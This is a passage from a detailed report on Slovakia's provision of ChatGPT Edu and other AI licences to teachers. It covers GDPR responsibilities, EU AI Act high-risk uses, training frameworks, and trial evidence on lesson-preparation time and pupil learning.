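That November the court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that Edu customers were again unaffected. This is an advantage of Edu, but it comes from the scope of orders in one lawsuit. Another court could order something different, because OpenAI's deletion terms for Edu make an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. The addendum commits OpenAI to telling customers about law enforcement demands for their data where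 the law allows.

### Who is responsible under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

The school is normally the controller of pupils' data. It holds the records and decides whether staff may use ChatGPT to work with them. A teacher who uses ChatGPT for work acts on the school's behalf. OpenAI is the processor under its addendum, and would become a controller if it used the data for its own purposes.

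The ministry need not handle pupils' data if it only pays for the licences. If it sets one retention period for every school, it is helping to make a controller's decisions and could become a joint controller with the schools. The ministry would be the controller of any records it collects on which teachers use their licences, and someone has to count those teachers if payment depends on use.

A school has some work to do before teachers enter anything about pupils:

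- It needs a legal basis. For ordinary teaching this is usually the public task that the law gives schools, so RVP.cz tells Czech schools that they need no special parental consent if they meet its safety conditions. The GDPR is the same in Slovakia, though the public task comes from Slovak education law.
- It needs a contract with the processor, which the ministry could sign on its behalf if it has the authority.
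- It has to tell parents and staff how it uses their data. The Czech guidance also asks schools to keep a list of their AI tools.
- It has to keep its paperwork in order. Legalion's *GDPR sprievodca* (2025), a Slovak law firm's guide, includes records of processing, internal rules and written instructions to employees.
- If the use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess the effects in advance. OpenAI undertakes to help customers with this where appropriate.

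Schools also have a data protection officer, who advises them and checks that they comply with the law, as STU's *Význam osobných údajov a citlivých informačných aktív* (2026) explains. A small school will want the ministry to prepare most of these documents once for all schools. The ministry is also better placed to audit OpenAI, which the addendum allows only once a year and at the customer's expense.

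Slovakia's data protection regulator, the Office for Personal Data Protection, has made no known statement about the licences. Its report on 2025, *Správa o stave ochrany osobných údajov*, opens with a general hope that innovation and the protection of rights will strengthen each other. The office's silence does not imply approval, because the GDPR requires a controller to consult the regulator beforehand only if the controller's own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce.

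### A class list with marks and special needs

Suppose a maths teacher has a spreadsheet with the names and marks of 24 pupils, and notes such as "dyslexia" or "ADHD, needs breaks". The teacher pastes the whole spreadsheet into ChatGPT Edu and asks for a study plan for each pupil.

ULC Legal's *ChatGPT at work* (2026) warns employers that pasting a list into ChatGPT can count as processing personal data. Here it clearly does. The notes are the most serious part because a diagnosis is health data. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that permits it for an important public interest. The school probably has a lawful reason to keep the notes in its own files, but it would have to show separately that sending them to ChatGPT was necessary for the same purpose.

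The GDPR allows a school to use only the personal data a task needs, and ChatGPT does not need a child's name to write a plan for practising fractions. A request that includes the name therefore breaks this rule, even if the school has signed the right contract and informed the parents.

The addendum also puts most of the responsibility on the school. The customer guarantees that it has given all necessary notices and has any consents it needs. OpenAI also writes that it does not intend any sensitive data to be transferred "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data", so the standard contract was not written for material such as lists of diagnoses.

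Even if OpenAI keeps the minister's promise, the list stays in the chat history. If the teacher uploaded it as a file, a copy may remain in the library after the teacher deletes the chat. A parent can ask the school for everything it holds on a child, and the school would have to find this copy too. If a stranger got into the account, the school might have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours.

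The teacher can get nearly the same help without the list. They might request a four-week plan on fractions for a 12-year-old who reads slowly, follows spoken instructions well and gets stuck when denominators differ, and another for a pupil who works quickly but loses concentration after ten minutes. Four or five such plans will probably cover most of the class. The teacher then matches them to pupils and adds the names in the school's own system.

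Replacing each name with a number, called pseudonymisation, is a weaker solution because, as STU stresses, it is reversible. Anyone at the school with the key can still identify "Pupil 7". A detailed description can also identify a pupil without a name, especially in a village school where only one child uses a wheelchair. It is safer to describe the learning need and leave out the diagnosis and the family's circumstances.

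This takes a little longer because the teacher has to write the descriptions and match the plans, but it removes most of the legal work. *Co nikdy nevkládat do AI*, a checklist from the Czech government's digital agency (DIA), similarly advises public employees to keep names and health data out of any external AI tool, whether free or paid.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to what people use it for. It treats four uses in education as high-risk:

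- deciding who gets into a school, or which school a pupil goes to
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

Lesson preparation normally falls outside this list, because a teacher who asks ChatGPT for a worksheet, a quiz or a simpler explanation of photosynthesis is not using it to judge a pupil. The general study plans in the example probably fall outside it too.

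A teacher can easily cross this line, however. If the maths teacher pastes in the marks and asks ChatGPT which pupils belong in the easier group, its answer helps determine what education they receive. Asking it to mark essays for a final grade is even closer to the Act's wording. A school that adopts a general tool for a high-risk purpose may even take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's supplier, which are much heavier than a user's. It is less certain how regulators would treat one teacher's occasional request.

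These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From then on, a school with a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and inform the people it affects. The Act's ban on using AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so a school can already get into trouble for using pupils' marks unfairly or unlawfully.

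Schools can deal with both laws together. In *Tillæg til ”Vejledning om lovlig brug af kunstig intelligens for uddannelsesinstitutionerne”* (2025), the Danish Ministry of Children and Education asks schools to first list their AI tools, with each tool's risk level and the personal data it handles. It then asks them to work out their own role and assess whether the use is lawful.

### Teachers on personal accounts

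OpenAI may use conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts to train its models unless the user switches this off, and switching it off affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but some may remain.

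The school cannot set a retention period for a teacher's free ChatGPT account, close it when the teacher leaves or retrieve a pupil's data from it for a parent. It also has no data processing contract with OpenAI for what the teacher enters. Pasting a class list into a free account would therefore be worse than pasting it into ChatGPT Edu.

The best data protection argument for official licences is that many teachers will use AI for work anyway, and they are safer doing so under a contract that their employer controls. The argument is weaker for a teacher who has switched off model training and never enters anything about pupils, because the better terms then have little to protect. Until the official accounts arrive, teachers who keep using their own free ChatGPT accounts do not have the protection Drucker promised.

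## What training and rules come with the licences?

Slovak teachers who receive an AI licence can also use a national framework of AI skills, an introductory handbook and an ethical code for schools. Training is more limited. The ministry's AI Days reached 100 schools in autumn 2025, and its next training project aims to reach 1,000 people. Slovakia has about 80,000 school teachers. Using ChatGPT is voluntary, but teaching pupils about AI is becoming compulsory, whether or not a teacher has a licence.

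### What a teacher should be able to do

The Slovak Ministry of Education announced on 10 February 2026 that it was preparing a framework of AI competencies, and published it in late March. The framework, *Rámec AI kompetencií pedagogických a odborných zamestnancov* (2026), covers specialist staff as well as teachers. It recommends no particular tools and comes with no course. The ministry built on UNESCO's framework for teachers but said it put more weight on risks such as dependence on digital tools and harm to mental health.

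The framework has five areas, each with three levels called Acquisition, Deepening and Creation. The table gives an example from the lowest level of each area.

| Area | What a teacher at the Acquisition level should do |
|---|---|
| Human-centred thinking and wellbeing | Spot situations where AI could weaken children's active learning or motivation |
| Ethics, law and safety | Understand why data protection, copyright and informed consent matter |
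| How AI works | Explain that AI generates its answers by probability |
| Use in teaching | Prepare lessons with AI, check its output and keep control of decisions |
| Professional development and administration | Use AI for their own learning and for planning work |

For example, a geography teacher at the Acquisition level who wants a worksheet on the Danube would ask ChatGPT for a draft, check the facts and decide what to keep. At the Deepening level, the teacher might make versions for pupils of different abilities, or have older pupils check ChatGPT's account of the river against an atlas. At the Creation level, the teacher might help the school rethink how it marks homework, since pupils can now generate a passable essay in seconds.

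The ministry expects new graduates of teaching degrees to reach the first two levels. It set no such minimum for teachers already in schools, although they are the ones getting the new licences. Their obligations are to come later, when the ministry writes the framework into the binding professional standards for each type of job.

Some of the skills will be hard to assess. The ministry calls its indicators observable, but several require only that a teacher "is aware of" a risk. The ministry also sets a very demanding principle that staff should use AI only when it demonstrably supports children's learning, development and wellbeing. It does not explain who would have to demonstrate this for a general tool such as ChatGPT.

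### Courses, a handbook and AI Days

The January agreement brought OpenAI Academy courses to the teacher-training faculties, but Drucker did not mention any for school teachers when he announced the terms in May. There is no known count of Slovak teachers who have completed an OpenAI course or earned an OpenAI certificate. These courses would be of limited use to a teacher whose school had ordered only Copilot.

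The national institute for education and youth, NIVaM, has a handbook that any teacher can use. In *Príručka nástrojov umelej inteligencie v praxi učiteľa*, Bajúzová, Fryk and colleagues (2025) present nine tools and suggest ways to use them in class. They call it an introduction and say it does not replace further training. ChatGPT gets a chapter of about three pages. Copilot and Gemini appear in a list of text tools but have no chapters, and Mistral is missing from that list. The handbook came out in October 2025, a year before schools could order the four tools, so teachers who received Copilot in November 2026 will find little about it there.

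AI Days were more practical. Between 1 October and 7 November 2025, 100 schools held workshops, discussions and open lessons where teachers could see AI in use. According to TASR's *Education Ministry*, 289 schools applied and the ministry supported the 100 best-prepared projects. Workshop topics included Google's AI tools, using Copilot effectively and making static teaching materials interactive. Each school received €2,000, according to the Slovak Ministry of Education's *AI in Education for Schools and Teachers*, or €200,000 in all. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, says schools could also spend the money on AI tools.

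The Slovak Ministry of Education has not published how many teachers took part. Its 2025 plan was for 2,800 primary and secondary schools to eventually have a digital coordinator, so AI Days reached about one school in 28. Choosing the best-prepared projects probably also favoured schools that were already active, which the ministry had warned could pull further ahead.

A digital coordinator may matter more than the training and rules to a teacher who gets stuck. Coordinators are school staff who help colleagues plan and use digital tools in lessons. In 2025 Slovakia had about 590 full-time coordinator posts at 900 schools, paid for by a project due to end in 2026. The ministry estimated that covering 1,000 schools in 2026/27 would cost the state at least €21 million, more than three times the €6.28 million that a year of ChatGPT for every teacher would cost at the January price. This difference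 may help explain why software is easier to promise.

### Rules for schools

Schools also have an ethical code for using AI. According to Radio Slovakia International's *Schools in Slovakia to Receive Ethical Code for Using AI*, an AI association prepared it with the non-profit Edulab and an association of primary schools. Its basic principle is that AI may support teachers but must not take over their authority to assess pupils or make decisions about them.

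The code rules out automated grading and deepfakes and sets age limits for using AI, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Slovakia Issues First AI Guidelines for Schools*. It also warns schools against entering pupils' personal data into AI tools. This rule is better for most teachers than a summary of the GDPR, because they can follow it without working out the legal basis for each request.

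The ministry backs the code and planned to recommend it nationwide, but each school would still decide whether to adopt it. The code is also somewhat at odds with the NIVaM handbook, which lists "automatic assessment" among the possible uses of specialised education tools. Bajúzová and colleagues may have meant marking multiple-choice quizzes, which few people would object to, but a teacher who reads both documents could reasonably wonder whether AI may mark an essay.

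### What the national project would add

The Slovak Ministry of Education planned more guidance and training in the national project, whose approval is still unconfirmed. In its March 2026 proposal, the ministry acknowledged that teachers and pupils mostly used AI individually and without coordination, and that schools lacked research-tested recommendations for everyday teaching.

The project would turn the existing ethical principles into practical instructions for kindergartens, primary schools and secondary schools. The ministry would update them as the technology and the law changed, and ask participating schools whether the instructions made sense. It would not publish a fixed list of approved tools, because it would soon be out of date. That is sensible, but schools would have to choose among Copilot, ChatGPT, Mistral and Gemini without a ranking from the ministry.

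The training would combine online and in-person sessions, with separate programmes for different groups of staff. Schools could also ask for an audit of how ready they are to use AI. Teachers in minority-language schools, such as Hungarian ones, would get help with checking AI output in their language. This would be useful because a tool that writes good English may be much less reliable with Hungarian chemistry terms.

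The ministry would run the training with lecturers, teaching advisers, outside experts and technology partners. NIVaM is its official partner, but the two full-time NIVaM posts in the proposal are for an international test of pupils. Most of the work would therefore fall to the ministry's own team, whose three full-time experts on AI and teaching methods would also have to analyse surveys and write guidance. If the technology partners take on some of this work, the ministry will have to make sure the courses also cover the weaknesses of their products.

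The ministry's targets are modest. It wants to test the use of AI in at least 100 schools and expects all 1,000 staff in the project to complete the programme successfully, although a 100% completion rate would be unusual for any training course. The worksheets and course modules would be open to everyone on the ministry's AI website, so the project could help many more teachers than it trains. The ministry acknowledged that staff would need extra time at first to learn to work with AI.

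### Why younger children would not use the tools

Under the proposal, kindergarten children and younger primary pupils would not use AI tools themselves, mainly for legal reasons. The project has to comply with the licence terms, contracts and age limits of the tools on the market. Staff could still use AI to plan and organise their work. The ministry gives no exact age at which pupils could start.

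There is also an educational reason, since children who are still learning to put a few sentences together gain little from a program that writes them. In the competency framework, the Slovak Ministry of Education asks staff to take children's development into account and to prefer activities without AI that build basic thinking skills and independent work.

Younger pupils would still learn how AI works. A class of seven-year-olds could, for example, sort pictures of cats and dogs by a rule and discuss what happens when someone mislabels half of them. The NIVaM handbook suggests *Quick, Draw!*, a Google game in which a computer tries to recognise a drawing. The project's rule would probably require the teacher to do the drawing, which may be better anyway because Google uses the drawings to train models.

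### When teaching about AI becomes compulsory

Slovakia is introducing AI literacy in primary schools first. The Slovak Ministry of Education's *Dodatok č. 4, ktorým sa upravuje Štátny vzdelávací program pre základné vzdelávanie* (2026), an amendment to the national curriculum for primary schools, took effect on 1 March 2026. The ministry announced at the time that AI literacy was becoming part of primary education. Under the 2025 plan, lessons were to begin in the 2026/27 school year.

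The plan places the new AI content in the area of mathematics and informatics, but it also widens digital literacy, which is part of every subject, into "AI and digital literacy". Ethics, civics, science, languages and art are all supposed to contribute. Even teachers who don't want a ChatGPT account may therefore have to discuss machine-written text with a class.

The 2025 plan also set 2026/27 as the start for secondary schools. Kohár reported that gymnáziá are to start before other secondary schools, so that date can now apply to gymnáziá at most. Whether they began in September is unconfirmed.

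The head teacher who said in July that nobody knows how this will turn out had good reason for doubt. In 2022/23, qualified teachers taught only 68.7% of informatics in the upper years of primary school, compared with 92.1% of mathematics. Schools that already struggle to staff informatics will need some of their other teachers to explain how AI works.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

A teacher whose school orders a ChatGPT licence can leave it unused, and the May terms include no penalty for doing so. It is less clear what happens if a head teacher wants all staff to prepare lessons with the same tool, because the ministry has not publicly explained whether "voluntary" applies to teachers or only to schools.

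Teaching about AI is different because once it is in the curriculum, teachers have to cover their part of it. They can do so without a licence, for instance by discussing a printed chatbot answer that contains mistakes.

Training could also become compulsory. In the 2025 plan, the ministry intended to use a change in the law on teaching staff that allows mandatory courses in AI and digital skills. Teachers could therefore have to attend a course on ChatGPT even if they are free not to use it.

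The professional standards may matter most in the long run. In the area of teaching, even the lowest level of the framework already includes using AI to prepare lessons. If the ministry copies that into the binding standards unchanged, teachers will be able to decline the ChatGPT licence, but they will have to use another AI tool instead. The ministry could avoid this by requiring teachers to understand and judge AI but not to use it.

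### Did access come before preparation?

One objection to the scheme is that the ministry handed out tools before preparing people to use them. The dates support part of it.

| Step | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu for trainee teachers | January 2026 | Ministry bought 20,000 licences in January |
| AI competency framework | December 2025 | Published on 26 March 2026 |
| Modular AI course for school staff | First quarter of 2026 | Training still "planned" in late March |
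| National project, including training | Call in May 2026, then 24 months | Approval unconfirmed |
| AI tools for all school teachers | End of 2026 | First tool available on 19 November 2026 |

The objection is correct for the trainee teachers. The Slovak Ministry of Education bought their licences about ten weeks before it presented the framework describing what they should learn to do.

Working teachers had more warning. The handbook came out a year before the first tool and the framework about eight months before, so teachers who wanted to prepare could read both. The licences also arrived later than the minister had intended, which gave them more time.

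Reading is a weak substitute for a course, and the Slovak Ministry of Education missed its own deadline for starting teacher training. In its 2025 plan, the ministry stated that training had to begin by the first quarter of 2026 for the new teaching about AI to start successfully. In late March it still described the training as planned, and no later launch of the modular course is known. The Council of the EU concluded in May 2026 that bringing AI into education should build on existing digital skills and needs guidance and support. By then Slovakia had written much of the guidance, but few schools had received the support.

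Some teachers were already using AI on personal accounts with weaker data protection, and holding back the licences until everyone had taken a course would have prolonged this. Teachers also learn to use a tool well partly by using it. A short course on checking answers and keeping pupils' data out of ChatGPT, taken when a teacher activates an account, would deal with the most urgent risks.

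## Do AI tools save teachers time without making lessons worse?

AI tools probably save teachers time on preparing lessons, but much less than the five hours a week that OpenAI reported for Slovak university staff. In a 2024 trial in England, science teachers who used ChatGPT spent about 25 fewer minutes a week preparing lessons for two year groups, and a blind review found no sign that their materials were worse. In a later trial in Turkey, however, pupils found lessons slightly less interesting when their teachers had an AI assistant.

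### OpenAI's survey in Slovakia

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI reported early results from a survey at Slovak universities. More than nine in ten educators said they felt more productive, and the reported time saving was around five hours a week. OpenAI did not give the number of respondents, the response rate or the questions, and no fuller account is known. It is also unclear whether the five hours is an average for all respondents or only for those who felt more productive.

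The respondents were probably lecturers in the Slovak Ministry of Education's January pilot. Lecturers who liked the program were more likely to keep using it, and probably more likely to answer a survey about it. This bias matters most when few people answer. At the University of Tartu in Estonia, only 299 teaching staff, about 11% of those invited, answered a survey on AI in spring 2025 (Laak, Ilves and colleagues, 2025, *Õppejõudude ja üliõpilaste tehisaru uuringu tulemused 2025*).

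Suppose 1,000 Slovak lecturers received the survey, 110 answered and 100 of those felt more productive. OpenAI could then truthfully report "more than nine in ten". The 890 who didn't answer might be just as pleased, or might never have logged in. If they saved no time, the average saving across all 1,000 would be about half an hour a week.

People can also misjudge how much time they save. A lecturer who gets a quiz from ChatGPT in two minutes has to guess how long it would have taken to write, and might not have written one at all without ChatGPT. A survey without a comparison group also cannot distinguish time saved by ChatGPT from time freed up by a quieter part of the semester.

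OpenAI could at least have published the questions. The *ChatGPT Edu Pilot Findings Report* from Virginia Tech, an American university, gives results for each question, including how often people used the program and how much time they thought it saved.

Even a perfect survey of lecturers would be weak evidence about school teachers, because the jobs differ. The Tartu staff used AI to draft slides, search and summarise research literature, and edit and translate texts. A primary school teacher does much less of this and spends most of the day teaching children in class, where ChatGPT saves no time.

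School teachers' estimates of how much time AI saves them vary widely. American teachers who used it for grading and lessons said it saved them six hours a week (Gecker, 2025, *Teachers who used AI tools to help with grading and lessons*). British teachers gave lower figures in June 2026. Among those who used AI at least weekly, 20% said they saved one hour a week, 19% said two hours and only 7% said more than five (Kenney, *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*).

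The British figures come from a YouGov survey of 1,033 teachers for Bett, an education technology exhibition. Bett published them with the computer maker Lenovo in *The state of AI in education 2026* (2026). Neither Bett nor Lenovo has an obvious reason to understate what AI can do, so the modest figures are more believable.

### The English trial

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds education research, and the Hg Foundation paid for a randomised trial. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran it in the summer term of 2024 with 259 teachers who taught science to pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 secondary schools.

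NFER randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT and asked teachers in the other half to avoid generative AI when preparing these lessons. Roy, Aston and colleagues explained in the study plan for *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* that whole schools were assigned because teachers in the same school often plan together and could have shared ChatGPT's output across the two groups. Teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly online diary for ten weeks. The main result comes from the last five weeks, after the ChatGPT group had had time to learn to use the tool.

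*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reported that in those weeks a typical teacher in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes for a typical teacher without AI. That saved 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

Teachers got this result with fairly light use of an old model. They had ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, and an online guide by the consultancy Bain & Company. They used ChatGPT for about a third of their lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz, according to NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries*. They rarely asked it to improve its first answer.

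To check quality, NFER collected examples of the teachers' materials and asked a panel of science teachers, who did not know the project's purpose, to rank them. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the groups, but this check was weaker than the measurement of time. Poet and Aston noted in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers sent in fewer materials than NFER had hoped and chose which ones to send. Teachers in both groups had little reason to submit a poor worksheet, so the check could have missed a difference between the groups' worst materials.

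The Education Endowment Foundation's summary of *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gave the time result a "high security rating", meaning the foundation considers it reliable. The random assignment justifies much of that confidence, but the diaries are self-reports and teachers knew which group they were in.

The size of the saving is also a little puzzling. If teachers had spread their preparation evenly, the third of lessons for which they used ChatGPT would have taken about 27 of the 81.5 minutes. Saving 25 minutes would then have meant removing nearly all that work, although teachers mostly used ChatGPT for one activity in each lesson. They may have used it for the lessons that needed the most preparation, since many of the others had ready-made materials. Some teachers in the ChatGPT group may also have recorded less time than they spent because they expected to save some.

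The trial also shows why a comparison group matters. Before it started, teachers estimated that they spent about two hours a week preparing these lessons. The group without AI later recorded 81.5 minutes, perhaps because the summer term was quieter or because a diary is more accurate than a guess. If NFER had studied only the ChatGPT group, preparation time would have appeared to fall from about 120 minutes to 56, a saving two and a half times as large as the estimate from comparing the two groups.

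### Comparing 31% with five hours

The 31% applies to one task, while the five hours a week may cover all of a lecturer's work. The table shows the English result as weekly time under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Time saved per week |
|---|---|
| Trial result, for about 5 hours of teaching | 25 minutes |
| Same saving for each hour taught, with 20 hours of teaching | 1 hour 41 minutes |
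| 31% of 10 hours of preparation | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 31% of 16 hours of preparation | About 5 hours |

A teacher would need to spend about 16 hours a week on preparation to save five hours on that alone. The English teachers without AI spent about 16 minutes preparing for each hour they taught. At that rate, a teacher with 20 hours of lessons a week prepares for less than five and a half hours, so saving five hours would leave about 26 minutes to prepare all of those lessons.

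New teachers, and those who write most of their own materials, may spend much longer preparing lessons and so save more time. Teachers can also save time on other work. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports a survey by Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers in England, in which 54% used AI for lesson planning, 41% for letters to parents and 39% for school reports. The five-hour figure is therefore possible for some teachers, but the English trial does not support it as an average.

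A smaller saving could still justify the price of a licence. A teacher who saves 25 minutes a week over 38 weeks would save about 16 hours a year. At the January price of €78.50, the state would pay about €5 for each hour saved.

This calculation assumes that the teacher would otherwise have no AI, which is no longer true of many Slovak teachers. Komárno (2026), a largely Hungarian-speaking town in southern Slovakia, published a survey in which 66% of teachers used chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their own work, and only 19% used no AI in their teaching work. The percentages fit a sample of 228 people, so they are only a local snapshot. A teacher who already uses a free account gains only what the paid version adds, and the English teachers saved their 25 minutes with a free version. Better data protection may be a stronger reason to pay for these teachers' licences than any further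 time saved.

### Later studies of time saved

Later studies report larger savings but have weaker designs. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) compared the planning time of teachers in Indian schools before and after they received a lesson-planning assistant. They saved an average of 2.02 hours a week, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 4.1 hours. If the results followed a bell curve, about three in ten teachers spent more time planning than before.

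More active users saved 2.64 hours a week and less active users saved 1.50 hours. The less active users may still have benefited from the tool, but such a large saving among them suggests that something else also reduced planning time. The difference between the two groups, just over an hour, is perhaps a better guide to the effect of using the tool more, although keen users may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

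The largest claimed saving comes from the developers of a Vietnamese planning tool. *ConnectED* (2026) reports that the tool cut the time needed to prepare a complete 45-minute lesson from three or four hours to 15–20 minutes. Teachers using a general AI tool took 60–90 minutes. Few teachers have three hours to prepare each lesson, so this comparison applies mainly to lessons written from scratch. The English teachers often started from existing materials and never spent three hours on a lesson, so they could not have saved that much time.

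Better evidence may come from England's £23 million programme for testing AI and other technology in schools. The government will judge it partly by its effect on teachers' workload, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*.

### What can use up the saving

Checking AI output takes time. In the Vietnamese study, teachers spent most of the remaining 15 to 20 minutes reviewing and approving it. Only about half of the teachers in the English trial found ChatGPT's output easy to review.

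In that trial, teachers who were less confident in their science knowledge saved more time than their colleagues. Poet and Aston point out that checking may be more work for these teachers. A chemistry teacher covering a physics lesson gets the most help from a ready-made explanation of electric circuits but is also more likely to miss an error in it. Some of the time saved may therefore come from checking too little, which the diaries would not show.

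Slovak teachers may have more to correct than teachers in England. AI models are trained on far more English text than Slovak, so they are more likely to produce an unnatural phrase or the wrong technical term in Slovak. Their lesson materials may also follow another country's curriculum. Current models are much better than ChatGPT 3.5, and basic grammar mistakes in Slovak are probably a smaller problem than worksheets that use terms missing from the class textbook.

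Teachers in England saved 25 minutes a week by using ChatGPT for about a third of five hours of lessons, or roughly 15 minutes for each hour of lessons it helped with. If a Slovak teacher spent an extra 15 minutes on each of those hours fixing the language and matching the curriculum, the saving would disappear. Correcting five quiz questions will probably take much less time than that, but correcting a full set of history notes might take more.

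Other work can also fill the time that AI frees. In the British survey, 51% of teachers who used AI said it had eased their workload, and 9% said it had increased it. But only 35% worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more.

The tool may still be useful if teachers work the same hours, because they could be spending the saved time with pupils, as Drucker hoped. Teachers in the English trial mostly used the saved time for other planning or teaching, or to reduce their workload, while some did marking or administration.

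The results of an American survey are closer to what Drucker hoped for. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of US school educators had used AI in the previous school year. Of those users, 64%, or about 38% of all educators, said it freed up time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them. These are again people's own impressions, and what matters most to a teacher may not be time with pupils.

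### Are the lessons any worse?

Experts who compare written lesson plans disagree on whether AI makes them worse. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) cites a study in music education in which teachers struggled to tell AI plans from human ones but still gave the human plans higher marks. The teachers looked for specific detail and knowledge of the classroom. A general AI tool lacks this knowledge unless the teacher supplies it, for instance by mentioning that the school has only six working keyboards.

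*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) reviews more favourable results. In one study, 12 teachers gave high marks for clarity and practicality to plans from a tool that follows an established theory of lesson design. In another, pupils taught from ChatGPT's plans scored about as well on a 25-question test as pupils taught from teachers' plans. The published statistics suggest a sample of only about 40 pupils, which is too small to rule out a meaningful difference in either direction, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the AI plans were at least as effective.

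Pupils' reactions to real lessons are more useful evidence. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teachers in a chain of Turkish schools, while the others worked as usual. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to Barshay (2026) in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Kirschner noted in *Efficient ≠ Good* that it covered fourteen schools and that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in the English trial.

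Pupils whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small change that would move a pupil ranked in the middle of 100 for motivation down about four places. Average exam results did not change, though pupils of weaker teachers did worse.

This trial matches Slovakia's situation better than the English one in one respect. The Turkish teachers without the assistant could still use other AI tools, so the researchers measured the effect of offering an official tool to people who already had alternatives, which is much like what Slovakia is doing with its licences. However, the schools were private, and the assistant followed the Turkish curriculum, while Slovak teachers are getting general products.

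The researchers also do not know why pupils liked the lessons less, because they did not observe classes or examine the materials teachers made with AI. Sungu suspects that some teachers used AI output with little editing and that their lessons lost their personal style. He also told Barshay that stronger teachers may treat the output as a first draft. This fits the pattern in the exam results, but the trial did not test it.

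The English and Turkish results can both be right. A panel judging whether a worksheet is accurate and clear cannot tell whether the class has already seen several similar ones. A lesson can also get duller when a teacher reads out a competent but generic explanation. Teachers can reduce this risk by using AI for routine parts, such as extra practice questions, and keeping their own examples and stories.

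### Marking

Few teachers use AI for marking so far. In the British survey, 8% of those who used AI had marked or graded pupils' work with it, while 76% had made lesson materials. In Komárno, only 6% used it to assess pupils or get feedback on their own teaching.

No More Marking, an English organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, concluded from a trial that AI is "very good at judging student writing", Schools Week reported in March 2025. The result is promising, but No More Marking was evaluating a method for its own field, and judging English essays is different from marking Slovak ones. Ranking essays by quality is also easier than explaining to a pupil why one paragraph does not follow from another.

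Slovak teachers will probably save less time on marking than you might expect from the American figure of six hours a week, because that figure includes help with grading and the Slovak ethical code rules out automated grading. A teacher could still ask ChatGPT for an answer key or a list of common mistakes, then mark the work by hand.

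## How could the licences affect pupils' learning, and how would Slovakia find out?

Nobody knows yet whether giving teachers AI licences will help or harm Slovak pupils' learning. In the most similar trial, at private schools in Turkey, average exam results did not change when teachers got an AI assistant, but pupils of weaker teachers did worse. Slovakia has not announced a study of whether the same happens in its schools. STU and TUKE will study university students, and ICILS 2028, an international test, measures pupils' digital skills. The ministry could still run a useful trial, because three of the four AI tools had not reached schools by 19 November.

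### From the teacher's licence to the pupil

Pupils get no accounts under the scheme, so the licences can affect them only through their teachers. This could happen in several ways:

- Teachers may produce better materials, such as three versions of a text on photosynthesis for readers of different ability.
- They may have more time for pupils, if they spend what they save on feedback and conversation.
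- They may get better at guiding pupils' own use of AI, because they know from experience what ChatGPT gets wrong.
- They may signal that relying on AI is acceptable. A pupil who recognises ChatGPT's style in a worksheet may see no reason to write the answers unaided.

In its 2025 plan, the Slovak Ministry of Education said the aims of using AI to support teachers include improving pupils' motivation and results, both of which researchers can measure.

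Drucker is counting on teachers who know the tools to guide pupils in using AI without weakening their critical thinking. The opposing worry is that pupils will let AI do their thinking whatever their teachers advise, and that official licences will make this seem acceptable.

Microsoft, which sells Copilot, a general tool that competes with ChatGPT, shares part of this worry. Its research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), warns that general tools "such as ChatGPT" can harm critical thinking when pupils use them without teaching safeguards.

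Drucker and his critics could therefore agree that careless use is harmful, but they would disagree about whether a teacher's advice is enough to prevent it.

### When pupils practise with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

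The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Only the practice differed between classes. Some pupils had their textbook and notes, some also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a version that gave hints. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers instructed the hint-giving version not to give away answers. They also gave it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which teachers at the school had written.

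The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results, shown here as scores out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
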